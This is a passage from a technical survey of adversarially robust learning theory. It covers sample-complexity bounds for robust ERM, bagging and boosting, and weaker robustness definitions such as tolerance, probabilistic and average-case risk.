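With k = 1,000, m = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 12%. A smaller k gives a better bound, so the last step keeps only a few voters, drawn at random from the boosted vote. The number needed depends on the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and classifiers swapped. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for every way of labeling them, some point receives exactly those labels. A random choice of about d* voters approximates the full vote at all points at once. Each voter depends on about d examples, so k is of order d·d*, and the learner needs about d·d*/ε examples up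 to logarithmic factors.

The dual VC dimension d* can be much larger than d. For half-spaces it is proportional to d, but in general the only guarantee is d* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1, and some classes reach this limit. When d = 10, d* can be 2,047, which would make the 2019 bound about two thousand times larger than the ordinary one. The learner also has to call RERM on the order of m^d times. Montasser and colleagues asked whether a number of examples proportional to d would be enough, and suggested trying ensemble methods such as bagging.

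### Majority votes over resampled data

Bagging trains the same method on many resampled versions of the data and takes a majority vote. In August 2026 Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that it closes the gap in the realisable case. For each voter, the learner picks a random t between m/4 and m − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t examples, and runs RERM on them. With order d* + log(1/δ) voters, the robust risk of the vote is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

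(d + log(1/δ))/m.

The proof depends on whether the adversary chooses a point in the ball separately for each RERM or one point for all of them. Against a single RERM, the adversary sees the trained classifier and then looks for a point in the ball that the classifier mislabels. In the construction with 300 inputs, this succeeds for a quarter of the data or more, on average. Against a vote, the adversary needs one point z that a large share of the RERMs mislabel. In that construction, different RERMs mislabel different points.

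To bound this share in general, let φ(x) be the point of U(x) that a RERM trained on a random sample is most likely to mislabel. This point depends on x and on the distribution of samples, but not on any particular sample, so replacing every x with φ(x) gives a learning problem with no adversary. A RERM makes no mistakes on the shifted training examples because it is right on the entire perturbation set of each original example, and evaluating H at the shifted points does not raise its VC dimension. Ordinary learning theory then bounds the average error at φ(x) by order d/m, up to a logarithmic factor that Montasser removes with a sharper recent result. If the majority vote of RERMs is wrong at some point of U(x), the probability of error at φ(x) is at least 1/2. By Markov's inequality, this happens on a share of the data of order at most d/m.

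This reasoning assumes a fresh sample for every voter, but the learner has only one sample. Resampling can substitute because any given example is absent from a resampled set with probability at least 1/e, about 37%. Testing the vote on examples its voters were not trained on therefore loses only a constant factor.

#### Why the number of calls depends on d*

Without an adversary, a majority vote over three independent calls to empirical risk minimisation is optimal. Montasser proves that under robust risk, no constant number of calls to RERM is enough for every class. For every d and every sample size m, there is a family of classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner making fewer than d* calls to RERM can fail. For some class in the family and some distribution that a classifier in that class fits perfectly, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/5 with probability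 at least 1/3. This holds even if the learner combines the returned classifiers by a rule other than voting.

Let B = 2^d − 1, so that d* = 2B + 1. In Montasser's classes, at most B classifiers disagree with the rest at any point, and for any group of up to B classifiers and either label, there is a point where exactly that group outputs that label. Suppose the learner has received 2B classifiers, split into halves P and Q. There is a point where the classifiers in P output 0 and all others output 1, and another where those in Q output 1 and all others output 0. Every classifier the learner has received gives the two points the same label, since those in P output 0 at both and those in Q output 1 at both. The perfect classifier, which the learner has almost certainly not received, outputs 1 at the first point and 0 at the second.

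The construction randomly rearranges the points so that the learner can't tell which is which. The learner can only guess, and it errs about half the time. The argument splits the returned classifiers into two groups of at most B, which is impossible if there are more than 2B of them. With d = 10, it rules out every learner that makes 2,046 calls or fewer. For half-spaces, where d* is proportional to d, the number of calls stays modest.

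### Counting the errors of a vote

In September 2026 Hanneke and Shaeiri independently obtained the same realisable rate, using little more than Sauer's lemma. Their learner, binomial bagging, runs RERM on every subset of the sample, including the empty one, and takes a majority vote of the 2^m resulting classifiers. The name comes from an equivalent description in which each example enters a random subset with probability 1/2.

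Suppose some member of H makes no robust errors on a sample of m examples. For each example i, we build the vote from the other m − 1 examples and check whether it labels all of U(x_i) correctly. Let q be the number of examples for which the vote fails this check. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q ≤ 60d, however large the sample and the perturbation sets are. For each of these q examples, we fix one point z_i in U(x_i) that the vote built without example i mislabels.

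First, at least 1/16 of the 2^m subsets produce classifiers that mislabel at least q/5 of the q chosen points. Half of the subsets omit example i, and their classifiers are the voters in the test of example i. At least half of these voters mislabel z_i, so at least a quarter of all 2^m classifiers do. The average number of chosen points that a classifier mislabels is therefore at least q/4. Let p be the share of classifiers that mislabel q/5 or more. No classifier mislabels more than q, so the average is at most p·q + (1 − p)·q/5. This bound must be at least q/4, so p is at least 1/16.

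Second, these classifiers produce few different error patterns. Record, for each classifier, which of the q points it mislabels. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (eq/d)^d such patterns if q ≥ d. At least 2^m/16 subsets lead to a pattern with q/5 errors or more, so some single pattern of this kind comes from at least

2^m / (16·(eq/d)^d)

different subsets.

Third, no pattern with many errors can come from many subsets. If a subset contains example i, RERM returns a classifier that is right on all of U(x_i), including z_i, because a classifier without robust errors exists. A subset can therefore produce a given pattern only if it omits every example on whose chosen point the pattern has an error. With at least q/5 such examples, at most 2^(m − q/5) subsets remain. Comparing the two counts gives

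2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d.

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q is large. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. The inequality fails for every d when q ≥ 60d.

The bound on q carries over to new data because all the examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so a new example behaves like the one left out. The robust risk of a vote built from m − 1 examples, averaged over samples, is at most 60d/m. With d = 10, about 60,000 examples bring this bound down to 1%. To get a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, Hanneke and Shaeiri build one vote from each of many initial segments of the sample and take a majority vote of these votes.

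Running RERM on all 2^m subsets is impossible in practice, but a random selection of them is enough. Each initial segment then needs on the order of d* + log(m/δ) calls, which can run in parallel, whereas boosting has to run its rounds sequentially.

### When no classifier is perfect

A fixed majority threshold is too crude if the lowest robust risk in H, written R*, is above zero. A majority vote can be wrong when only half the voters are wrong, so its error can be up to twice the voters' average error. This changes only a constant if the average error is of order d/m, but if R* is 0.1, it can add ten percentage points of error that more data won't remove.

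Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore keep the score, which is the share of voters that output 1, and learn a threshold for it. They average the scores from many initial segments within the first two thirds of the sample, then choose the threshold with the fewest robust errors on the last third. If the largest difference between the score and the label over an example's ball is 0.3, then 30% of the thresholds between 0 and 1 make a robust error on that example. The average robust risk over all thresholds therefore equals the average worst-case error of the score. The best threshold does at least as well as the average, so the factor of two disappears.

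The resulting classifier has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a robust risk of at most

R* + C·(√(R*·B) + B), where B = (d + log(1/δ))/m

and C is a constant that depends on neither H, U nor the distribution. With B = 0.0001, the excess over R* is 0.0001·C if R* = 0, about 0.001·C if R* = 0.01, and about 0.005·C if R* = 0.25. Montasser's result for this setting has an additional factor of log² m under the square root.

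| Learner | Assumption | Examples needed (order) | Calls to RERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single RERM (Ashtiani and colleagues) | D finite | (D log D + log(1/δ))/ε² | 1 |
| Boosting (Montasser and colleagues) | R* = 0 | d·d*/ε, up to logarithms | order m^d |
| Bagging (Montasser) | R* = 0 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | order d* + log(1/δ) |
| Binomial bagging (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | R* = 0 | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | 2^m, or a random selection |
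| Binomial bagging with a learned threshold (Hanneke and Shaeiri) | none | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | one for every subset of each segment |

No learner can improve on the last three sample sizes by more than a constant factor for all U at once, because ordinary PAC learning is the special case U(x) = {x}. A particular pair of H and U may need far fewer examples, as when the adversary can turn any input into any other. Hanneke and Shaeiri pose the open problem of finding an exact formula for the number of examples a given pair needs.

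The votes in the table generally lie outside H, but for some classes a learner can replace the vote with a member of H. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of its members, some member of the class agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share 1/k of them differ from it. When k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner for the realisable case that needs order (k·d·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The class with the isolated zeros has an infinite projection number. If we take many of its classifiers for one group of inputs, at most one outputs 0 at any point, so the member the definition requires would have to output 1 throughout the group's balls, and no member does.

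### Particular distributions

The 2026 bounds match those of ordinary learning, so Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not require more data. They compare robust and ordinary learning on the hardest distribution for each. Their conclusion is therefore compatible with *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning on the same distribution.

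The model of Schmidt and colleagues, like the example of Zhai and colleagues, has two normally distributed clouds, centred on θ for label +1 and on −θ for label −1, and the two labels are equally likely. The vector θ has n entries and length √n, and every feature has the same standard deviation σ, of order n^(1/4). A learner can multiply each input by its label and use the average of the results as the weights of a linear classifier. This method needs only one example for a standard risk of at most 1%, but it needs order r²√n examples for an equally low robust risk against an ℓ∞ adversary of constant radius r. No other method does much better, because when θ is random, every learner with fewer than about r²√n/log n examples has an expected robust risk of nearly 1/2.

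With n = 10,000 features, entries of θ equal to ±1, and σ = 5, one example gives weights of ±1 plus noise with standard deviation 5. On ordinary inputs the noise largely cancels in the sum, and the classifier is more than 99.9% accurate. But an ℓ∞ adversary can shift the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about 40,700, compared with 10,000 for θ. At r = 0.5, the shift is about 20,000, twice the typical score of 10,000, so nearly every input is vulnerable. Averaging ten examples reduces the standard deviation of the noise in each weight to 1.6 and the sum of absolute weights to about 15,000, which brings the robust risk at r = 0.5 below 1%.

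These numbers are consistent with the bounds that hold for every distribution. Half-spaces in 10,000 dimensions have VC dimension 10,001, so for the hardest distributions a learner needs a multiple of 10,001 examples even without an adversary. The normally distributed classes are an easy case, in which the adversary increases the number of examples needed from one to order √n, still far below n.

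The distribution also determines how many examples a well-chosen method can save. In a second model of Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches a class pattern only slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for accuracy. But if r < 1, taking the sign of each perturbed feature restores the original input exactly, so a learner that does this first needs no more examples than it would for accuracy alone. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and adding a similar rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust.

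### Overfitting in adversarial training

Schmidt and colleagues started from a gap between training and test accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, their network classified almost all training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Yang and colleagues later found the same kind of gap on that dataset. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues found only a small gap, and accuracy under attack was around 90%.

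The theory offers two explanations for the overfitting. Schmidt and colleagues favour the first, that there is too little data for any learner to succeed. Later results fit this explanation, since the CIFAR-10 networks that reach more than 70% accuracy under attack were trained on vastly more images. Those networks are also much larger, though, so more data may not be the only reason for their accuracy. The second explanation is that a single RERM, the idealised form of adversarial training, is the wrong method. Montasser interprets the overfitting as a practical counterpart of the proof that proper learners can fail. That proof relies on a class designed for the purpose, and Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of neural networks used in practice behaves the same way.

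The 2026 bounds do not distinguish between the two. If a network can fit every possible labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000, so a bound of 60d/m on the robust risk is at least 60. Adversarial training also differs from RERM because it minimises a surrogate loss against an attack that may miss the worst point.

The proofs suggest training several networks adversarially on random halves of the data and letting them vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose this direction but did not try it, and it is unknown whether it would reduce robust overfitting. An attack on the vote has to find one image that fools at least half of the networks. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound allows for distributions where this is easy, because its proof uses a single perturbation for each class that works against any classifier a learner could have produced from so few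 examples.

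## Weaker forms of the definition

Robust risk counts an example as an error if the classifier mislabels even one point in its ball. The class on which every proper learner fails depends on this strictness, because its classifiers mislabel only one isolated point in each vulnerable ball. Random noise would almost never hit such a point. Weaker definitions either don't count such errors or hold the learner to an easier standard, and each gives up some protection against an adversary who searches the whole ball.

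### Tolerance

Nobody knows the exact radius up to which a perturbation is harmless, so there is little reason to insist on the best classifier for one particular r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, therefore judge the learner at radius r but compare it with the best classifier at the larger radius (1+γ)r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's output ĥ must satisfy

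R_r(ĥ) ≤ inf R_(1+γ)r(h) + ε, with the infimum over all h in H.

In the example on the line, every threshold has a robust risk of at least 0.10 at r = 0.05. With a tolerance of γ = 0.2, the comparison radius is 0.06, where the lowest robust risk is 0.12. A threshold at 0.57 has a robust risk of 0.12 at r = 0.05, so it passes the tolerant test for any ε. When ε is close to zero, the ordinary test accepts only thresholds in or very near the range from 0.45 to 0.55.

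The adversary can still use the whole ball of radius r, but the learner may end up far from the best robust risk at that radius. Suppose half of all examples lie at 0 with label 0 and half at 1 with label 1. At r = 0.48, a threshold at 0.5 has zero robust risk. With γ = 0.1 the comparison radius is 0.528, the two balls overlap, and no classifier has a robust risk below 1/2. A learner that always answers 0 then meets the tolerant requirement, although its robust risk at r is 1/2. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger radius, the tolerant learner must come within ε of zero at r, as the original definition requires.

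#### RERM and linear classifiers

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) can fail even on simple classes, and tolerance can make it succeed in some of these cases. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) considers linear classifiers whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin. RERM learns half-spaces when the perturbation sets are norm balls, but for general perturbation sets every proper learner can fail on this class.

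The construction uses a sphere of radius slightly larger than W. Every allowed boundary cuts this sphere, so every classifier outputs 1 somewhere on it. The construction has six inputs, all with true label 0, and divides the sphere into 15 patches, one for each pair of inputs. The perturbation set of an input contains the five patches whose pairs include it. A classifier that outputs 1 in a pair's patch makes a robust error on both inputs in the pair, so every classifier is vulnerable on at least two inputs. For each pair, there is a classifier that outputs 1 on the sphere only in a small cap inside that pair's patch, so it is vulnerable on no other input.

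The argument from the 300-input example also applies to 3m inputs with one patch for each group of m inputs, so m examples are not enough for any proper learner. The patches of one perturbation set are scattered over the sphere, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues concede that practical attacks are unlikely to look like this.

Their remedy is to enlarge every perturbation set by a random distance s, up to the permitted tolerance, and then run RERM. This proper learner works if the classifiers are regular, meaning that every point lies in some ball of a fixed radius where the prediction is constant. Linear classifiers are regular, while classifiers with isolated exceptional points are not. The learner uses on the order of d·n/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of features.

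The lowest robust risk on the sample never falls as s grows, and it stays between 0 and 1, so it can rise sharply at only a few values of s. A random s typically avoids these values, so slightly smaller sets give almost the same risk. Regularity then ensures that if a smaller set contains a mislabelled point, there is also a small ball of mislabelled points, which a finite grid can detect.

#### Almost proper learners

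Without regularity, tolerance does not make proper learning possible, even for balls. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025) prove this in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* with a class of VC dimension 1. Each classifier has its own prime number p and outputs 1 only at the distances r/p, r/p², r/p³ and so on from certain inputs. These points come arbitrarily close to the inputs, so every ball around such an input contains one, and judging the learner at a smaller radius does not help.

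However, a small correction to the output of RERM is enough. The 2025 learner runs RERM at radius (1+γ)r to obtain a classifier h, then gives each point z the label that h assigns to most of the ball of radius γr around z. Ashtiani and colleagues call the result "almost proper" because it is a smoothed version of a member of H.

Suppose the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within r of an input x. Then h is wrong on at least half of the ball of radius γr around z, which lies inside the ball of radius (1+γ)r around x. With two features and γ = 0.1, the small disc has 0.83% of the area of the large one, so h mislabels at least 0.41% of the large disc. A finite set of points is enough to detect every mistaken region of this size, for every classifier in H. The set can miss isolated errors, but smoothing removes them. A single RERM generalises when the perturbation sets are finite.

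A second version handles the agnostic case. It chooses a grid such that every point is within γr of a grid point, runs RERM so that it checks its predictions only at the grid points within (1+γ)r of each example, and gives every new input the label of its nearest grid point. On the line with r = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, grid points 0.02 apart suffice, and RERM has to check at most seven of them per example. The number of grid points in a ball grows exponentially with the number of features, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number.

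Unlabelled inputs can reduce the number of labels needed here too. If some classifier in H has zero robust risk at the larger radius, the learner tries every labelling of the unlabelled inputs and keeps one classifier for each labelling that H can fit robustly. It then needs labelled examples only to choose from this finite list.

#### After the 2026 bounds

When Ashtiani and colleagues introduced tolerance, the best general bound on sample size without it could be exponential in d. The 2025 smoothing learner needs on the order of d·(log d + n·log(1+1/γ))/ε examples in the realisable case, up to logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-10 image and γ = 0.1, the term n·log(1+1/γ) is about 7,400. Montasser points out that bagging needs only on the order of d/ε examples without any tolerance. Tolerance therefore no longer has an advantage in the known sample sizes.

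The smoothing learner still has an advantage in computation, because it calls RERM once, while bagging may need on the order of d* calls. The 2022 paper also gives a learner that never solves a robust problem. It perturbs the training inputs at random, runs ordinary empirical risk minimisation on them and smooths the result. This recipe is common in practice but can fail without tolerance. In the realisable case, the learner needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. All the smoothing learners need many evaluations of h at prediction time to find the majority label in a ball.

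### Probabilistic robustness

A different relaxation leaves the radius alone and ignores perturbations that are rare. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a probability distribution over the perturbations of x, such as the uniform distribution on the ball, and a share ρ between 0 and 1. An example counts as an error only if more than a share ρ of its perturbations receive the wrong label:

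R^ρ(h) = P(P(h(z) ≠ y) > ρ),

where the inner probability is over the random perturbation z of x and the outer one over (x, y).

In the example on the line, let h switch at 0.6 and let z be uniform within 0.05 of x. For an input x from 0.55 to 0.65 with true label 1, h mislabels z with probability (0.65 − x)/0.1. This exceeds ρ = 0.1 when x is below 0.64, so the errors are the inputs from 0.5 up to 0.64. The risk is 0.14, compared with a robust risk of 0.15 and a standard risk of 0.10. For general ρ it is 0.15 − 0.1ρ. At ρ = 0.9 this is 0.06, less than the standard risk, because some inputs that h mislabels have enough correctly labelled neighbours that they don't count as errors.

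The difference from robust risk is small in one dimension but large in many. If z is uniform in an ℓ2 ball in 3,072 dimensions, its displacement in any fixed direction has a standard deviation of r/√3074, or about 0.018r. A linear boundary 0.042r from x therefore cuts off 1% of the ball. A linear classifier meets the requirement at ρ = 0.01 with 4.2% of the distance margin needed for robustness over the whole ball.

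Robey and colleagues use this definition to compare accuracy and robustness for two normally distributed classes. As the dimension n grows, the lowest probabilistic risk of a linear classifier approaches the Bayes risk for every ρ between 0 and 1/2, but not for ρ = 0. With means at distance 1 from the origin, unit variance, r = 0.5 and n = 3,072, the lowest probabilistic risk is about 0.164 for ρ = 0.01, compared with a Bayes risk of 0.159 and a lowest robust risk of 0.309.

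#### The cost against an attacker

An adversary can search for perturbations in the share ρ that the definition ignores. Robey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 by drawing random perturbations of each image and minimising the average loss over the share ρ with the highest loss. The table gives accuracies on test images for perturbations within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An image counts as correct at ρ = 0.01 if the network labels at least 99% of its perturbations correctly.

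| Training | Unperturbed | Random noise, average | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistically trained network keeps almost all of its ordinary accuracy and is the best of the three at ρ = 0.01, but it is no more robust to an attack than an ordinary network.

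*PRBench* (2025) defends the weaker notion because many applications only need the risk of adversarial examples to stay below an acceptable threshold. This argument is reasonable when perturbations come from sensors or the weather, but not when someone benefits from an error.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that a finite number of samples cannot verify that the mislabelled share is at most ρ. If 100 random perturbations of an image all receive the right label, the 95% upper confidence bound on the mislabelled share is still about 3%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 perturbations, all labelled correctly. Sampling therefore bounds the share only at a chosen confidence level. Exact checks of the ordinary robust loss are often impossible too, but here sampling at least controls the error.

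Probabilistic robustness also depends on the distribution of perturbations. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate for when that distribution is unknown. Some recent work defines the term differently. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026), probabilistic robustness is the probability that a random perturbation fails to fool the classifier, with no threshold ρ.

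#### When proper learning becomes possible

Under uniform noise, the classifiers with isolated zeros are not a problem, since a random perturbation hits a single point with probability zero. Robey and colleagues also give classes for which probabilistic learning needs far fewer examples than robust learning. But Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, prove that for every ρ below 1 there is a class of VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn under the probabilistic loss. Their proof uses ordinary norm balls as perturbation sets, with uniform noise.

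For ρ = 0.1, every classifier in the class mislabels the same tenth of each ball, which is just within the limit. Each classifier also mislabels a thin sliver of its own in some of the balls, which raises the mislabeled share of those balls above 0.1. Different classifiers' slivers do not overlap, so they play the same role as the isolated zeros.

The threshold causes this failure, because a tiny change in the mislabelled share can change the loss from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues find three ways around it for classes of finite VC dimension:

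- Replace the jump with a slope. If the loss is the mislabelled share divided by ρ, capped at 1, an input with 5% of its perturbations mislabelled has loss 0.5 at ρ = 0.1. Choosing the classifier in H with the lowest average loss on the sample then works, with order d/(ρ²ε²) examples up to logarithms.
- Judge the learner at ρ but compare it with the best classifier at a stricter level ρ* < ρ. The learner minimises the number of errors at ρ*, and the required sample grows as 1/(ρ − ρ*)².
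- Compare the learner at ρ with the lowest robust risk in H. RERM then succeeds for any distribution over the perturbations, with order d/(ρ²ε²) examples up to logarithms, and it does not need to know that distribution.

The last two results both use a sloped loss that lies between the two thresholded losses. This loss generalises well, so a classifier that does well on the stricter thresholded loss in the sample also does well on the looser one for new data. In the third case, RERM may return a classifier with a high robust risk, but for most inputs the points it misclassifies fill only a small part of the ball.

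### Average-case risk over random noise

The weakest of these definitions removes the threshold and averages over the noise as well as over the data:

average-case risk = P(h(z) ≠ y), for (x, y) drawn from D and z a random perturbation of x.

The risk under random perturbations is the standard risk on noisy data, so ordinary learning theory applies without change. Wang and colleagues call it the total statistical robustness metric. One random perturbation per test example is enough to estimate it, because the errors of single draws average out over the test set. Training on a surrogate for it only requires adding noise to the training inputs and takes no more computation than ordinary training.

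Average-case risk never exceeds robust risk over the same perturbation set, but it can be 0 when robust risk is 1. This happens if every ball contains a single misclassified point, which the noise hits with probability zero. Ordinarily trained networks come close to this extreme. The one in the CIFAR-10 table has an average-case risk of 8.69% and a robust risk of at least 98.75%.

The average-case risk also bounds the probabilistic risk, though not the robust risk. If more than a share ρ of the perturbations fail for every input in a group, that group contributes more than ρ times its probability to the average. The probabilistic risk is therefore at most the average-case risk divided by ρ, so an average-case risk of 0.1% guarantees a probabilistic risk of at most 1% at ρ = 0.1.

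Wang and colleagues present the measure as a complement to robust risk. In their example, scanners in different hospitals add random noise to medical images. A network that resists every perturbation on 80% of the images but often fails under noise on the other 20% would misdiagnose many patients. Wang and colleagues would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall, even if an adversary could fool it more often. Robust risk ignores how badly a network performs on the images where it is not fully robust. Randomised smoothing turns behaviour under noise into a worst-case guarantee, but for the smoothed classifier rather than the original.

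### Unknown perturbation sets

The definitions so far assume that the learner knows the perturbation map U. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) assume instead that the learner has a possibly infinite list of candidates that includes the true map. What the learner can do depends on whether the candidates are ordered, meaning that for any two of them, one gives every classifier in H a margin region at least as large as the other does.

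Balls of different radii in one norm are nested, but balls in different norms may not be. For images of 784 pixels, a linear score that depends on a single pixel can change more in the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 than in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1, but the sum of all the pixels can change more in the ℓ∞ ball.

If the candidates are ordered and some classifier in H has zero robust risk for the true candidate, finite VC dimension is enough for learning. The learner can look for the largest candidate under which some classifier fits the whole sample. The true candidate is no larger, so that classifier also fits the sample under the true perturbations.

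Without a perfect classifier, a learner needs to know the radius as well as the examples. In the striped example, the true labelling function has a robust risk of 0.36 at r = 0.02 and 1 at r = 0.1, while the constant classifier has 0.5 at both radii. The training data do not depend on the radius, so a learner choosing between these two classifiers from the data alone must make the same choice in both cases. If it chooses the constant classifier, its risk is 0.14 higher than the better one's at r = 0.02. If it chooses the true labelling function, its risk is 0.5 higher at r = 0.1. Guarding against the largest radius would lead it to choose the constant classifier even if the true radius were 0.02.

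#### Learning from attacks

A perfect attack oracle can supply the missing information. For a given classifier and input, it either confirms that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction or returns one that does. Lechner and colleagues prove that with such an oracle, every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, even if no classifier in the class is perfect, as long as the candidate perturbation sets form a finite number of ordered families.

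For arbitrary perturbation maps, the known guarantee (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) requires the Littlestone dimension to be finite. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent presenting examples one at a time can force on the best learner. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, because the opponent can always pick a point between the remaining thresholds. Montasser's bagging result reduces the number of oracle calls in this setting from exponential in d and d* to polynomial in both, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

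These guarantees depend on the oracle's "robust" answers being correct. PGD and similar attacks can miss an adversarial perturbation, in which case a learner that uses them as the oracle will treat a non-robust point as robust.

#### Abstaining

Another weaker form of the definition lets the classifier abstain. Lechner and colleagues' loss counts abstaining as an error on an unperturbed input but not on a perturbed one. If there are finitely many ordered families and some classifier in H has zero robust risk for the true family, the learner then needs only examples. It can train one classifier for each family that fits the sample and give a label only where all of them agree. For most inputs, the classifier for the true family is correct on every permitted perturbation, so any label they all agree on is correct. All of the classifiers are accurate on unperturbed inputs, so they rarely disagree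 there.

Some classes can be learned in this way from examples alone, while every learner that cannot abstain fails on them even with a perfect attack oracle. However, an adversary can make the classifier abstain. This does little harm if a person can check the doubtful cases, but it may be enough for an attacker if the system has to act immediately.
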